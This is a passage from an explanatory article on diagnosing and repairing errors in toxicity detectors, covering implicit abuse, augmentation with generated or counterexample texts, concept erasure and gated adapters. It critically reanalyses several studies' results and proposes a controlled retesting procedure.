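| Open insult | 1 | 4, 6, 3, 7 | 1.0 |
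| Hostile hint | −4 | −1, 1, −2, 2 | 0.5 |
| Remark about the weather | −7 | −4, −2, −5, −1 | 0.0 |

Harmless tweets can also score low, as the last row shows, because they don't resemble explicit abuse. People therefore still have to label the selected tweets to find the implicitly abusive ones.

The example also suggests a simpler way to select tweets, which is to rank them by their "abusive" logit. With a linear head, a tweet's contribution is its own logit minus a constant, so ranking by degree of explicitness gives the same order, apart from ties. RoBERTa's head isn't exactly linear, but low explicitness scores probably go mainly to tweets that the detector classifies as harmless with high confidence. The usual alternative is to select tweets with low classification confidence, which are close to the threshold.

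### What the added tweets changed

Nejadgholi and colleagues retrained the Wikipedia detector with between 1,000 and 6,000 tweets from the training part of East-Asian Prejudice, where most of the abuse is implicit. The best results for each selection method were:

| Added tweets | F1, East-Asian Prejudice | F1, COVID-HATE | F1, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| 3,000 with the lowest degree of explicitness | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
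| 4,000 with the lowest confidence | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| All 16,000 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

These results fit the diagnosis. Performance improved much more on the mostly implicit tweets than on the mostly explicit ones in COVID-HATE, and it didn't fall on the Wikipedia comments. AUC also rose from 0.64 to 0.81 on East-Asian Prejudice.

The comparison doesn't show that implicitness was the reason. The added tweets came from the same dataset as the test tweets, so the detector may have learned the dataset's vocabulary and labelling rules. Adding 3,000 randomly chosen tweets from that dataset would have been a suitable control. The researchers also used the test tweets to decide how many tweets to add, which probably slightly inflates the best results for both selection methods. On COVID-HATE, which they didn't use for this decision, the two methods differed by only 0.02.

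Labelling rules seem to matter. A detector trained only on East-Asian Prejudice reached an F1-score of 0.74 on that dataset, compared with 0.58 for the detector trained on all of both datasets. East-Asian Prejudice labels only hostility towards East Asian people or institutions as abuse, so a rude tweet about something else is a negative example there but would probably count as toxic under the Wikipedia labels. Training a separate detector for the new kind of abuse might therefore work better than retraining the old one.

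### Adding toxic texts without the suspect words

Garg and colleagues tried a different repair after concluding that their detector relied too heavily on insulting and obscene words. They asked a language model for 1,000 toxic sentences that contained none of the words in their first Targeted Lexicon Set. They call this lexicon-free augmentation and used it to see whether over-attribution persists when the added toxic texts don't share those words. They added the sentences to their smaller training set of 4,000 comments, half of them toxic, and repeated the test on the 200 Surge AI comments:

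| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless comments flagged | 9 of 104 | 15 of 104 |
| Toxic comments missed | 9 of 96 | 9 of 96 |
| All errors | 18 | 24 |
| F1-score | 90.98% | 87.99% |

The repair failed, because false positives increased and the detector missed as many toxic comments as before. Garg and colleagues write that it reduced the overall number of misclassifications, which contradicts their table. They may have been thinking of three harmless comments that, they report, the detector had flagged before retraining but then classified correctly. If it corrected those three, it must also have made nine new false positives. In a separate cross-validation, the F1-score fell less, from 85.60% to 84.37%.

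The increase in false positives could be due to chance. The false positive rate rose by 5.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3 to +14 if the two runs are treated as independent. Comparing the same comments before and after the repair is also inconclusive. There were nine new false positives and three corrected ones, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time by chance.

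If the increase is real, the suspect words may have contributed little to it. The additions raised the toxic share of the training set from 50% to 60%, and a detector trained on a larger share of toxic comments tends to flag more comments. Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2020), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, observed this when they rebalanced Civil Comments from about 8% toxic to 50%. For comments that mentioned an identity, such as a religion or gender, their best model's false positive rate rose from 0.03 to 0.11, while its false negative rate fell from 0.08 to 0.05.

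The change in Garg and colleagues' training set was smaller but could still matter. Raising the toxic share from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds of "toxic" by 1.5, which adds about 0.41 to the logit if the detector fully adjusts to the new proportion. A harmless comment with a predicted toxicity probability of 0.42 would then rise to 0.52 and become a false positive at a threshold of 0.5. Class weights, which make errors on the rarer class count for more in training, could cancel this shift. The researchers used class weights for their target model but don't say whether they recalculated the weights after adding the sentences. Adding 1,000 toxic sentences that do contain the suspect words to another copy of the detector's training set would have distinguished between the two explanations.

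The repair also doesn't address the suspected cause of the false positives. Suppose 220 of the original 4,000 comments contain a suspect word and 200 of these are toxic. Adding toxic sentences without the word leaves the toxic share of comments with the word at 91%, so the detector gets no new evidence that the word can be harmless. Among comments without the word, the toxic share rises from 48% to 59%, which could cause new false positives.

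The quality of the additions may have made this worse. One of them is "Can you please stop spreading misinformation and lies?", which many raters would consider a legitimate complaint. Nine of the ten additions that Garg and colleagues print also contain "you", a word that Yue found could cause false positives, so the repaired classifier may rely on direct address instead of insults.

### Adding harmless texts with the suspect words

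A more direct repair for these false positives is to add counterexamples, harmless texts that contain the suspect words. Garg and colleagues reject this because they consider the words inherently toxic. They also argue that if such harmless sentences occurred naturally, the model wouldn't need improving.

Their own test comments are evidence against this objection. After retraining, the detector correctly classified the harmless comment "Damn it feels great to see a good Bulls team" and another that uses a stronger swear word to praise a hammer. People clearly write such sentences, and a detector can still misclassify them if its training data contain too few. The objection is stronger for words like "idiot", which are rarely harmless, but people do use them about themselves or quote them to criticise abuse.

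*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-controlled test of counterexamples. Its detector gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic training comments but 0.5% of all training comments. If about 10% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test data, then about 60% of those containing "gay" were toxic.

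For each affected identity term, the researchers added harmless passages from Wikipedia articles until the term was no more common in toxic comments than expected. They did this separately for comments of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short. In total they added 4,620 passages to a set of 127,820 comments. They didn't label all the passages, but people checked 1,000 of them and found 99.5% harmless.

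As a control, Dixon and colleagues trained another detector with 4,620 randomly chosen passages from Wikipedia articles. They trained each version ten times and tested it on 77,000 short sentences built from templates, half of them toxic, with 51 identity terms. To measure how unevenly a detector treats the terms, they compared the error rate for each term with the overall rate and added up the differences:

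| Measure | Original | Random passages | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences in false positive rates | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Differences in false negative rates | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
| AUC, template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| AUC, ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |

The sums appear to cover all ten training runs, because 51 differences of at most 1 can't add up to 74. If so, the false positive rate for a typical term differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points originally and by 10 with counterexamples. The random passages didn't help, so adding more harmless text can't explain the result.

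This supports a diagnosis much better than the other studies' evidence does, but the random passages apparently didn't have the same balance of lengths as the counterexamples, and length may matter on short template sentences. The sums also measure only how evenly errors are spread, so a detector that missed every toxic sentence would have no differences in false negative rates. The higher AUC on the template sentences makes such a failure unlikely here.

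*TIDE* (2023) repeated this experiment with other ways of finding counterexamples. Choosing texts by human annotations of which groups they mention, instead of by keywords, gave more equal results across groups but lower overall performance. Adding generated variants that differed as much as possible from the originals gave the highest AUC and the most equal results. The dataset was synthetic, but these findings suggest that varied counterexamples work better than many similar ones.

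Reichert and colleagues encountered the same problem. They added paraphrased template sentences about different groups and tested the detector on 1,984 tweets in which members of the US House of Representatives mentioned an identity. If all these tweets were harmless, their detector wrongly flagged 6.9% of them and Perspective 10.3%. Most of the tweets that only their detector flagged were positive messages, such as Ramadan greetings, that mentioned groups less common in the training data. The test doesn't measure missed abuse, so a detector that flagged nothing would have scored 0%.

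A concept diagnosis can help developers choose counterexamples more precisely. *Towards Procedural Fairness* uses its direction scores to recommend adding positive and very positive texts about gay people, Black people and Muslims. It recommends adding very negative texts about disabled people, because the detector responded too weakly to such texts. Adding only neutral mentions of all four groups would address neither problem well.

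### Removing a concept from the representation

Developers can also change how the model uses a concept without collecting new texts. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, describe concept erasure as removing information about a concept from a representation while preserving as much of the rest as possible. If r is the representation and v is a CAV of length 1, the simplest version is:

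r′ = r − (r · v)v

With r = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 2, so the new representation is (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). Its dot product with v is 0, so it has no component along v.

The concept may still be recoverable from other directions. Linear methods such as INLP and LEACE prevent any linear classifier from predicting the concept, but a non-linear one may still succeed. In the earlier sarcasm example, the sarcastic and sincere comments have the same average representation, so a method that removes the difference between the averages would remove nothing. Saillenfest and Lemberger instead learn a projection that makes the whole distribution of representations look the same with and without the concept. Projecting onto fewer dimensions removes more information.

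Erasure can be costly when the concept is connected to the task. Saillenfest (2026), in *MUtE*, removed gender from representations of short biographies and trained new classifiers to predict people's occupations. The gap below is the typical difference between men and women in the share of people whose occupation the classifier identifies:

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|
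| No erasure | 80.0% | 16.4 points |
| MUtE | 70.2% | 9.1 points |
| KRaM, an earlier method | 51.2% | 5.6 points |

Saillenfest also tried keeping the original representations and adding artificial ones with the gender switched. This reduced the gap from 17.1 to 10.5 points, while accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 76.1%. As with the toxicity detectors, adding counterexamples did less damage than removing the concept.

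In toxicity detection, erasure makes sense only for concepts that should not affect the decision. Erasing "insult" would remove much of what the detector should recognise. Erasing mentions of groups would stop the detector from flagging "I live with two Muslims" because of the group, but it would also make "I hate women" harder to distinguish from "I hate oranges". *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) warns that erasure doesn't guarantee fairness, because a sensitive attribute can be entangled with content the task needs. Saillenfest adds that a model may start to rely on related information instead, such as a dialect that suggests a person's race.

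### Turning concepts down with a gate

*Gated Concept Adapters* describes a milder intervention. Its toxicity detector predicts each label from concept values, so the researchers could freeze the trained network and learn only a multiplier for each concept and label, plus a small correction to each label's constant. The logit for a label becomes:

logit = sum of (concept value × weight × multiplier) + constant + correction

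The multipliers start close to 1. If a concept adds 1.2 to the logit, a multiplier of 0.5 reduces its contribution to 0.6. The researchers trained this gate to preserve the original predictions, reduce false positives on comments that mention an identity, and make the logit change less when one identity replaces another. Nobody had to name the concepts or select the ones related to identity.

They evaluated the gate with measures from Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. These are versions of the AUC, which compares a random toxic comment with a random harmless one. They differ in which of the two comments mentions the identity:

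| Measure | Toxic comment | Harmless comment | Before the gate | After the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPSN AUC | No mention | Mentions identity | 0.905 | 0.934 |
| BNSP AUC | Mentions identity | No mention | 0.970 | 0.951 |
| Subgroup AUC | Mentions identity | Mentions identity | 0.895 | 0.892 |

A low BPSN AUC suggests false positives on comments that mention an identity, and a low BNSP AUC suggests missed abuse in such comments. The gate reduced the first problem but worsened the second, as the share of wrongly ordered pairs fell from 9.6% to 6.6% for BPSN and rose from 3.0% to 4.9% for BNSP. Both changes are several times larger than the variation between training runs.

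Subtracting the same amount from the score of every comment that mentions an identity would raise BPSN AUC, lower BNSP AUC and leave subgroup AUC unchanged. The results come close to this pattern, so the gate seems mainly to have lowered the scores of these comments, whether abusive or harmless. It did not make the detector better at telling abuse of a group from harmless mentions of it.

The average change in the logit after swapping identities fell from 0.45 to 0.24, but the gate was trained directly to reduce this change. The F1-score for overall toxicity fell from 0.708 to 0.698. The researchers describe the result as a trade-off and don't claim to have eliminated bias. The trade-off may be worthwhile for a platform that mainly wants fewer false positives about minority groups. A more informative test of a diagnosis would be to check whether the multipliers that moved furthest from 1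 belong to the concepts that the analyst had blamed.

### A procedure for retesting

To find out whether a repair worked for the expected reason, an analyst can proceed as follows:

1. **Write down the prediction.** Before retraining, state which errors should disappear and which should stay the same.
2. **Collect fresh comments.** Choose them because they contain or lack the suspected concept, not because the detector got them wrong. Almost any retraining will correct some of the original errors, especially those close to the threshold.
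3. **Prepare a matched control.** Add the same number of texts with the same labels, similar lengths and the same source, but without the suspected concept. For an intervention inside the model, weaken another concept that has a similar influence on the logit.
4. **Train each version several times.** Set each threshold on separate validation data by the same rule, so that a general shift in scores doesn't look like a repair.
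5. **Count both types of error.** Do this separately for comments with and without the concept, and record new errors as well as corrected ones.
6. **Repeat the concept attribution.** If the diagnosis was right, the detector's response to the concept should have changed in the comments where the errors became rarer.

An analyst would need a test set of about 480 harmless comments for each version of the detector, instead of 104, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false positives as large as the one Garg and colleagues found. Testing both versions on the same comments usually reduces the number needed.

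Suppose the earlier tests with "damn" suggested that a detector relies too heavily on swearing. The developers add 1,000 harmless comments that contain swearing to one copy of the training set, and 1,000 that don't to another. These invented error rates show a successful repair:

| Test comments (invented data) | Original | Control | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, with swearing | 20% | 18% | 8% |
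| Harmless, without swearing | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Toxic, with swearing | 5% | 6% | 7% |
| Toxic, without swearing | 30% | 31% | 30% |

False positives on comments with swearing fall by 12 percentage points, compared with two for the control. The other errors barely change, so the results support the diagnosis. If the control's false positive rate had also fallen to 8%, adding harmless comments of any kind would explain the improvement. If the repaired detector had missed 20% of the toxic comments with swearing, it would probably have learned to score all swearing lower without learning when swearing is abusive.
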